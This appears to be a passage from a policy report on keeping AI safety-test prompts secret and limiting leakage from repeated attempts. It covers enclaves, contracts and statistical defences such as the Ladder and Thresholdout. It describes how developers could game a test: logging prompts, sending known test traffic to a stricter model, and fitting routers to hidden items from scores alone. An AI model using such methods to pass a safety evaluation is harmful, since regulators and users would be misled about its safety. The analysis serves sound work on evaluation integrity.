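Keeping questions hidden is easy with an open-weight model, because the tester can run it on its own machines. A proprietary model normally runs only on its owner's servers. The tester sends questions through an API, the interface that other programs use to reach the model, and the owner receives them in plain text. The owner could instead give the tester the weights, but they are expensive to produce and easy to copy. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside tester that has received a leading model's weights just to keep its questions secret.

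Even when a start-up builds its chatbot on an open-weight model, a regulator may need the start-up's help to test it. The start-up may have added further training, standing instructions and filters, and the regulator would need all of these to test what users get.

### What AILuminate hides

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons divided its test prompts. Three suppliers wrote prompts on 12 hazards. Some prompts ask for harmful help outright, and others add a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, one for practice and one for official grades, and kept further prompts in reserve. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four tests built from these sets.

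| Test | Prompts | Who can get the prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Anyone | Open-source model |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Developers, under licence | Open-source model |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Developers, under licence | MLCommons' private judge |
| Official | 12,000 | Nobody outside the test | MLCommons' private judge |

MLCommons scores answers with a private judge, a group of language models that it does not name. A developer that had the judge could use it to filter its own model's answers and get a perfect score.

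In its answers to common questions, MLCommons states that the online practice test and the official test have no prompts in common. It describes the practice test as a random subset of "approximately 50%" of the full prompt set, which means 12,000 of 24,000 prompts, not half the official ones. A leak of half the official prompts would be serious, because knowing half the prompts in a test can raise a model's score from 90% to 95%. The percentage does not appear in MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, which were online in November 2025. The size of the sets may have changed since then, as MLCommons announced in 2026 that it would replace prompts continuously.

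*Technical Users* also seems to mistakenly call the demo test a sample of the official test, which would mean that 1,200 official prompts are public. Ghosh and colleagues describe the public prompts as a tenth of the practice set, which is more plausible because the official set is confidential.

The practice set could still help a developer prepare for the official test. MLCommons let suppliers write variants of one idea as long as they were not essentially the same prompt, and a random split can put variants of the same idea in both sets. If an idea has four variants and each is equally likely to land in either set, a variant in the official test has a 7 in 8 chance of having at least one other variant in the practice set.

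The official prompts are also secret only from the public. Official testing requires the model to be available through an API or a hosting service, so a proprietary model's owner can receive all 12,000 prompts. Ghosh and colleagues list this as one way the test could fail. The prompts' secrecy then depends on what the developer does with them.

### Promises and contracts

The weakest safeguard is a developer's promise not to log the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that such promises and strict contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. But Trask and colleagues, who include all three, warn in the technical paper that prompts could still slip into later training by accident. For example, a service may copy messages into error reports or backups, and the engineers who later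 assemble training data may not know that some came from a test. In China, a promise to keep no records would also be hard to reconcile with a provider's duty to monitor users' messages.

A tester can sometimes catch a provider that breaks such a promise. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them. A regulator could similarly include a unique web address in a few questions. A visit to the address would show that a person or program had read the question, but a developer could store the question without anyone visiting the address.

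A contract is stronger because it can limit who may see the questions, require their deletion and set penalties. AILuminate's rules forbid developers to tune a model to refuse the test's topics selectively. A developer that advertises a result must sell the system with the same weights, standing instructions and safety features that MLCommons tested. MLCommons checks compliance partly through developers' own declarations, and even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. But penalties deter only developers who expect to be caught. Comparing a model's results on exposed and reserve questions makes violations more likely to be caught, but uses up some of the reserve.

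The tester and developer can also agree on a separate channel for the test, with logging turned off and the usual defences against abuse suspended. This reduces accidental copying of the questions, but the developer then knows which messages belong to the test, and a dishonest developer could send them to a stricter model. If the tester uses ordinary accounts under false names, the developer can't easily single out the test, but the questions end up in its normal logs.

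### How a secure enclave works

The strongest safeguard is to put the model and the questions on a machine that neither the developer nor the tester can look into. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the company that operates the computer can't read it. The encryption key is created when the enclave starts and disappears when it stops.

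Each side also needs to know what software will receive its data, which it can check through a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into every chip, and the chip uses them to sign a report on the software it is running. The report contains a fingerprint of each layer of software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. A user can compare these fingerprints with ones calculated from the published source code.

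Attestation confirms which program is running but not that the program is safe. A program that sends the questions to the developer will still match its fingerprint. Both sides therefore have to read the code first, but each side's code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side hide parts of its code. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

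With PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, a test takes seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The tester prepares the questions and the code for the test.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed report and checks the signature and the fingerprints. Each request includes a new random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.
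4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions with a fake model or fake questions.
5. Each side uploads its files through an encrypted connection that leads directly into the enclave.
6. Each side reads the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves or rejects it.
7. The enclave runs the code that both have approved and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should have them. It then shuts down.

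### The pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Isaac and colleagues announced the first test of a company's proprietary model on another organisation's secret questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits, tested it on AILuminate reserve prompts, which no model had processed before. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

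An earlier trial had no secrets to protect because it used public material. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the British AI safety institute ran it in 2024 with the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology question set. Trask and colleagues note that the sample had five questions.

Trask and colleagues describe the method as returning aggregate results to the tester, but in AVERI's test, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. A regulator would also want to decrypt the answers so that it could check and rescore them. The paper is evidence that the procedure can work, but it reports no scores, so it doesn't show how often Gemini refuses.

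The pilot also had acknowledged shortcomings compared with the full design. Some of Gemini's code relied on Google's own components, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much work. AVERI could not inspect all of that code or have the tool check it against the approved list. Google told AVERI about this in advance, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders also can't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys.

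Google's role is a bigger concern because the enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is meant to protect users from a cloud operator they don't trust, but here the operator also owned the model under test. A regulator could reduce this risk by renting the enclave from a company unconnected to the developer and verifying the reports itself. An outside review of the set-up would also be useful, since half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google and the rest belong to the other participating organisations.

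Trask and colleagues describe legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and cite a computing slowdown of less than 5%. If no questions leaked, a regulator could keep one bank of 1,000 questions instead of writing 7,200 new ones a year. At $1,500 to $2,500 a question, that would save $9.3–15.5 million in the first year, or about $15,000 to $26,000 for each of 600 services. These savings are a rough guide to what the regulator could afford to spend on hidden testing. Legal and engineering work on a first test could easily cost more than that, but later tests should cost less if everyone uses the same contract and software.

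The pilot ran on a single graphics chip, and Trask and colleagues have yet to extend the method to the largest models, which need many machines working together. Protected hardware doesn't rule out leaks either. Miller points out that Phala, apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter disconnected, runs only on such hardware, though the leak may have happened before the prompts reached the protected machines.

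An enclave alone also cannot show that the tested model is the one on sale, since a developer could upload a stricter version. The regulator can record a fingerprint of the uploaded weights, but it needs to compare this with a fingerprint from the live service. It may be able to get one if developers adopt "private inference", in which customers' prompts also go to attested machines. Miller reports that OpenAI was testing it in November 2026. With private inference, a regulator could test the live service as an ordinary customer, without negotiating an arrangement with each developer.

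### Public design with private questions

Hiding a question now does not help if the developer already has it from an earlier test. AVERI avoided this problem by using reserve prompts. Secrecy also doesn't show that the questions measure the right thing. A secret bank may be full of easy questions, leave out a serious risk or count a correct answer as a failure, and outsiders are less likely to notice these flaws than in a public one.

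Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a test's content private and making its design public. They use "content" to mean the questions, answer keys and scoring rules, and "design" to mean the description of what the test should measure and the evidence that it does.

They take the SAT, the American college admission test, as a precedent. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, including for different groups of students. Outside experts also review the test. The American standards agency NIST similarly tests face recognition software that companies submit, using images the companies have not seen and often keeping those images secret afterwards. NIST publishes its methods and results, including analyses of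 demographic bias.

NIST's arrangement is the closer parallel, because developers give NIST their software and never see the test. But this only works if companies are willing to hand over their software, and AI developers guard their weights far more closely.

The proposal also needs a change before a regulator could use it. Truong and colleagues would hide scoring thresholds, though elsewhere they call for openness about scoring criteria. A company that needs to pass a test to sell its product should know what counts as a refusal and what the pass mark is, and publishing a pass mark of, say, 95% does not reveal any questions.

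Economic theory gives some support to hiding other details. Truong and colleagues cite a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which a tester announces two possible sets of weights for the parts of a test and picks one at random. Under certain conditions, test takers then prepare for every part. A regulator could similarly publish its list of risks but not how many questions each will get. A developer that ignored one risk could then no longer count on that risk getting few questions. But other studies the paper cites found that hidden rules can make a test less accurate, and that test takers who share information can gain an advantage. Chinese companies that ask their peers about the audit may already have that advantage.

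Some researchers argue against any secrecy, because hidden parts of a test can conceal bias and favour people with inside access. They think testers should deal with leaks by constantly adding new questions. A regulator that used each test form once and then published it would come close to this. Others would keep nearly everything secret because models can memorise so much. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the US government has a secret framework for deciding which leading models companies may release. The group Protect Democracy sued to see it and received 132 pages, which revealed very little. Without a public design, outsiders can't debate whether such a test covers the right risks.

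### Conflicts of interest and wrong verdicts

Private questions require more trust in the people who write them. Truong and colleagues point to Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks models with its own secret tests. The tests may resemble the data it sells, which would favour its customers. MLCommons has a different conflict, because developers help design its test, AILuminate. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, from MLCommons, names Amazon and Anthropic among the organisations in the test's working group.

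MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that several outside suppliers write the prompts, and that developers have little long-term incentive to cheat. The last point is doubtful, since MLCommons offers its grades as a guide for buyers. Using outside suppliers is a better safeguard. According to Trask and colleagues, the suppliers work under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons does not share their prompts widely within the working group.

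Wrongly scored questions are harder to find when only the tester can see them, and a few can decide whether a model passes. Suppose six of the 300 should-refuse items on a form are actually harmless. A good model answers them, and the regulator counts six failures. If the model has a 95% chance of refusing each of the other 294, the six errors cut its chance of passing from 57% to about 7%.

Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's judge to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. These errors have a limited effect on most AILuminate grades, which compare a model with reference models scored by the same judge. With a fixed 95% pass mark, they could make a model fail when it should pass.

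Developers therefore need a way to contest a failing result. MLCommons accepts questions about official scores by email but does not let developers see the prompts their models failed. That may be tolerable for a voluntary test, but a regulator that keeps a product off the market should have to show why. The Hangzhou company that failed its first audit did not clearly learn the reason, so it had little to base an appeal on.

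### Publishing old questions and inspecting new ones

If the regulator uses each form only once, it can publish the questions and scoring rules right after the test date. Developers can then check their results, and outsiders can look for gaps and mistakes. MLCommons has reserved the right to release its prompts under a public licence.

Publication works less well for a bank that stays in use. If the regulator replaces the oldest 10% of questions each month, each question stays in use for ten months, and a developer whose model failed on it in the first month would have to wait until it was retired to see it. Some questions may also be too dangerous or disturbing to publish, and the regulator could withhold those and release the rest. It should give a model's harmful answers only to that model's developer.

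An independent auditor can check the questions while they are still secret, looking for wrongly scored questions, missing risks and ties between question writers and developers, and then publish the findings without the questions. The auditor doesn't need to read the whole bank. If 300 randomly chosen questions from a large bank contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the bank's error rate is below 1%.

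The auditor could also hear appeals. If the limit is 15 failures and a model failed to refuse 20 of 300 questions, it would pass if the auditor overturned five of those failures. The auditor would have to read only the 20 questions and answers, and the developer would not see any of them. But this means the developer could not argue its own case. If the developer needs to, the regulator can show it the disputed questions and then retire them. Replacing 20 questions would cost $30,000 to $50,000 at the exam prices above.

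An auditor could also leak the questions, and so must be independent of both the developers and the regulator. Finding a suitable auditor may be difficult because AI auditing is a young field. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI as helping to set audit standards but not performing audits, and notes that most outside auditors can access models only through public APIs.

With single-use forms, the regulator needs the auditor mainly before the test, to catch bad questions before they affect anyone's result. Once the questions are published after the test, others can do most of the checking. If a bank stays secret for months, developers would depend almost entirely on the auditor for fair treatment, so the auditor should have the power to overturn a result.

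## Limiting what repeated attempts reveal

A secure enclave stops a developer from reading the questions, but the developer still gets a result and can change a failing model and try again. A model slightly below the pass mark will sometimes pass by luck, and more attempts make this more likely. The developer can also use each score to decide what to change next. Using a new form of the test for each attempt stops the developer from adapting to particular questions, but repeated attempts still increase the chance of a lucky pass.

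### Passing by luck

The 95% mark allows 15 failures on 300 should-refuse items. If a model's true refusal rate is p, its chance of passing one form is

P = Σ C(300, i) · (1 − p)^i · p^(300 − i), summed from i = 0 to 15,

where i is the number of items the model fails to refuse. Over k attempts, each on a freshly drawn form, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − P)^k. For a model with p = 0.93, this gives 10.3% for one attempt and 66.1% for ten.

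| True refusal rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 93% | 10.3% | 27.7% | 66.1% |
| 94% | 27.9% | 62.6% | 96.2% |
| 95% | 56.8% | 91.9% | over 99.9% |

Luck therefore hardly helps a poor model, but a nearly adequate one will eventually pass by luck if it gets enough attempts. The lawyer who told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail was describing a system with no limit on attempts. In such a system, companies are slowed mainly by the audits themselves, which can take months.

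A developer can save time by submitting several variants of a model at once. The variants tend to fail on the same questions, so each adds less chance of a lucky pass than an independent attempt would. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimate that 27 related variants give as much chance of a lucky result as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. For models that refuse 93% of requests, that would mean a 42% to 87% chance that at least one passes. This range is only a rough guide, because Yang and Chen studied a model's lead over a competitor, not a fixed pass mark.

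### Learning from scores alone

A developer can fit a system to test questions without reading them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) demonstrates this with routers, which pass each prompt to one of two language models. An attacker submits many routers that assign prompts to the models at random, and sees which routers score well. The attacker then builds a final router that sends each prompt to the model most of the high-scoring routers chose.

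Suppose a regulator keeps using one test form with 300 should-refuse and 300 should-answer items. Two models each handle 90% of both kinds correctly and never fail on the same item, so they disagree on 120 of the 600. A router that randomly picks which model answers each item gets about 60 of those 120 right, and the better half of such routers average about 64. A majority vote among the better half combines their small advantages. After 200 submissions, the final router gets about 92 of the 120 right and scores 95% on both kinds of item, but it gets only 90% of new questions right.

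An automated test could easily score one product 200 times, though no regulator would audit it that often. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls such repeated scoring a slow information leak, and notes that the 10,000 scores on ARC-AGI's private set all came from the same 100 tasks.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses an earlier version of this attack, in which the false gain is proportional to √(k/n) for k submissions and n hidden items. So for the same number of submissions, the false gain with 5,000 hidden items is about a third of the gain with 500.

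### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a way to answer many queries from one hidden set, which they call Thresholdout. It needs a second set that the developer can see. On a refusal test, this could be a practice bank. The regulator chooses a tolerance T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and then handles each submitted model as follows:

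1. Calculate the model's refusal rate on the practice bank and on the hidden bank.
2. Add random noise to T, and check whether the two rates differ by more than the result.
3. If they don't, report the practice rate, which the developer could have calculated itself.
4. If they do, report the hidden rate with random noise added, and reduce B by one.
5. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

If T is 3 points and a model refuses 96% of the practice bank and 95% of the hidden one, the regulator will usually report 96%. If the rates are 99% and 91%, it will usually report something close to 91% and use one unit of the budget. Because of the noise, no single hidden question affects the reported rate much, so a developer can't work out how its model did on that question.

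Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − β, the answers to m submissions all lie within τ of the true rates, provided that fewer than B submissions have a practice rate more than τ/2 from the truth and the hidden bank is large enough. With the settings in their theorem, it is large enough when

n ≥ 1536 · B · ln(4m/β)/τ².

The formula requires n to be about 4.1 million items to keep the error to at most five points over ten submissions, with 95% confidence and B = 1. For banks of 500 or 5,000 items, its error bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The method should do much better in practice, because the proof covers the worst case and uses large constants, but the regulator couldn't cite the theorem as assurance.

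Thresholdout also suits analysts who rarely overfit. An AI developer will probably train on the practice bank until its model refuses nearly everything in it. The refusal rates on the practice and held-out banks will then differ at every submission, so every submission will use up some of the budget, B, making it an ordinary cap on attempts.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method needs no practice bank. It reports a score only when a model clearly beats the developer's previous best:

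1. Calculate the new model's error rate on the hidden items.
2. If it is lower than the best reported rate by more than a step η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

If the step is two points and the best refusal rate so far is 90%, a model that scores 91.5% gets "90%" back, so its developer can't tell that the last change helped. This defeats most of the router attack, because random submissions rarely beat the best score by a full step, and each new record makes the next one harder to set. Blum and Hardt simulated a version of the attack against 4,000 hidden labels. Ordinary scoring became badly biased as submissions increased, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

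After t attempts, the probability that the reported best differs from the true best by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · ln(4t/η) + 1).

The table shows what this guarantees over ten attempts at 95% confidence, with η chosen to give the smallest error. For comparison, the top row uses a standard bound for models the developer chose before seeing any score.

| | 500 items | 5,000 items |
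|---|---|---|
| Ten models chosen in advance, all scores reported | within 8 points | within 2.4 points |
| Ladder | within 37 points | within 17 points |
| Reusable holdout, B = 1 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The Ladder's bound of 17 points is too wide to help a regulator that has to tell 93% from 95%. Reducing it to two points would take nearly four million items.

The step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it from the data. The new model must beat the previous best by more than s/√n, where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two models' scores. Suppose that, on 300 items, the new model is right on nine that the previous best got wrong, and wrong on three that the previous best got right. Its lead of 2 percentage points is larger than s/√n, which is about 1.15 points, so the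 regulator reports the new score.

The Ladder has two drawbacks for a regulator. It tracks the best model a developer has submitted, while the regulator needs to know about the model going on sale. It also assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the required number of items grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a company with five subsidiaries would need to count as one participant.

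### Totals, categories and pass or fail

The simplest way to reveal less is to report coarser results. For a model that refuses 95% of requests, separate scores for 17 risks carry about 30 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A single total out of 300 carries about 4 bits, and a pass or fail carries at most one. Dwork and colleagues prove that if a developer has received k bits in all, the chance of a misleading result on its next model is at most 2^k times what it would be if the developer had received none. Each additional bit therefore doubles this worst-case bound.

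Allouah and Duchi show that category scores also undermine the Ladder, because a model can set a record in one category without improving overall. With a fixed number of categories, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of categories is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

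They also ran their router attack on four public collections of language-model tests. In one version, the attacker saw a router's category scores whenever no earlier router had matched or beaten it in every category. In the other, the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record. The score gap between reused and fresh questions, measured at the 90th percentile of trials, averaged 8.4 points with category scores and 4.1 without. The attacks used 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, so they show that the weakness exists but provide little evidence about what a developer could gain from five attempts.

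If a regulator reports only pass or fail, every result a developer receives before it passes is a fail. The developer learns nothing from these results except how many there have been, so it may as well have chosen its whole series of models before the first test. The chance that an inadequate model gets through is then at most the chance for one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts, even if the regulator uses the same hidden form every time. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) makes the general point that coarse results limit the possible histories to a tree, which in this case has a single branch, and that a tester can control the error rate over the whole tree.

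At the 95% pass mark, the bound is useless for ten attempts by a model with a true rate of 93%, because its 10.3% chance of passing each attempt, multiplied by ten, exceeds 100%. If the regulator allows 11 failures instead of 15, that model has a 1.07% chance of passing one attempt and at most a 10.7% chance of passing at least one of ten. But a good model with a true rate of 97% would then pass a given attempt only 81% of the time. The protection also weakens once a developer returns with updates, because the developer can then learn from a mix of passes and failures.

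### What happened on real leaderboards

Experience with older machine-learning competitions is more reassuring than the theory. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions in which entrants repeatedly checked their scores on one hidden set before a final ranking on another. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. When Blum and Hardt reran one Kaggle contest, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as ordinary scores. They suggest that people who act only on clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder.

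Kaggle's rules also give entrants no reason to fit a model to the first set, because the final set decides who wins. A developer facing a refusal test has no such reason to hold back if its product is approved on a score it can improve by repeated attempts.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is closer to that situation. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and AI companies advertise their rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 variants that Meta tested privately in the month before it released Llama 4. Arena let companies choose which variant to publish and did not require them to disclose the other scores.

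To measure how much this helps, the team submitted two identical copies of a model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but picking the best of many variants exploits that noise. With intervals about as wide as those, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

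The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. In one passage, Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points from ten variants, and in another at about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena says that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, as several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on Arena's leaderboard. Arena's defence also depends on a steady supply of new questions from users, which a regulator with a fixed bank does not have.

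### Retake rules for people and for models

Examination bodies commonly make candidates who fail wait before retaking the test, cap their number of attempts and give them a different form each time. The wait gives candidates time to study and to forget the questions, and keeps them from using up forms too quickly. The cap limits their chances of passing by luck, and the new form makes remembered questions useless.

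A waiting period mostly just slows an AI developer down, because its logs don't fade as a person's memory does. The wait can still help if it gives the regulator time to write a new form. A cap on attempts works as well as it does for people if it applies to the developer rather than to each named model. A 93% model has a 28% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, compared with 66% in ten. New forms prevent adaptation more completely than they do for people, but only if no questions are reused. The ledger of what each developer has seen would ensure this.

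Medical software offers a closer comparison. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers programs that mark possible abnormalities on scans. It discourages testing a retrained program on old cases, because the program may become tuned to them. If a company reuses cases anyway, the guidance recommends drawing them at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each one is used, logging every use and showing developers only summary results. It also recommends reporting results separately for reused and new cases, which amounts to comparing exposed and reserve items. The recommendations are not binding, and the company keeps the test data itself, so it relies on some of its employees to withhold the data from others.

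### Registering the model and counting attempts

The FDA's guidance also calls for a record that the company finalized its program before the test and of what other versions it tried, including any whose results it did not report. A regulator could likewise require the developer to register the exact model before each attempt, including its weights, standing instructions and filters. Every registered attempt would then produce a recorded result, so the developer could not quietly drop the bad ones. Singh and colleagues recommend the same for Arena, along with a published cap on private variants, such as three at a time.

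Registration also helps show whether the tested model is the one released. In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena that was customised to appeal to human voters, and Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that gives the public early access to a model on Arena must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Companies may still test several variants, but Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

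A developer may test as many variants of its model as it likes on its own questions. If it then registers only the best of 27, any luck in that selection doesn't carry over to the regulator's questions. The regulator therefore needs to count only the attempts on its own bank.

Updates to approved products count as attempts too. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) compares rules for approving a series of versions. If a regulator accepts any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the last version, five updates can take a model from 97% to 92%. Comparing each update with the original version or setting a fixed pass mark prevents this, unless a worse version passes by luck.

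After a failure, the regulator can set a stricter pass mark or use a longer test form to make the next attempt harder to pass by luck.

| Second attempt | Model at 93% passes | Model at 97% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 items, at most 15 failures | 10% | 98% |
| 300 items, at most 13 failures | 4% | 93% |
| 300 items, at most 11 failures | 1% | 81% |
| 600 items, at most 30 failures | 3% | over 99% |

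The longer form means more work for the people who write the questions, but it is better for everyone else. It keeps the 95% standard, and a developer that has really fixed its model is almost certain to pass. If the regulator doubles the form's length for each further attempt, a model with a true score of 93% has about a 13% chance of passing within three attempts, compared with 28% if every form has 300 items.

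### What to tell a developer that fails

Reporting only "fail" protects the bank but gives a developer little information about what to fix. The developer may then ask its peers, as the Hangzhou company did, which spreads knowledge of the test anyway. If it doesn't know which risk its model handles badly, it may also make the model refuse more requests of every kind, which makes the model worse for users.

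A regulator that keeps its bank in use could limit its report to naming the risks where a model clearly did badly. With about 18 items per risk, it might name any risk with four or more failures. If a model refuses 95% of requests on every risk, the report would name at least one risk about 17% of the time. If a model refuses only 70% on one risk, the report would name that risk 84% of the time. For a good model, such a report carries about 1.5 bits of information, compared with 30 bits for exact scores on each risk. The developer could then use a practice bank on the same risks to look for the fault as often as it likes.

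A regulator that publishes each form after using it once avoids this trade-off. It needs only the cap and the longer second form to deal with luck.
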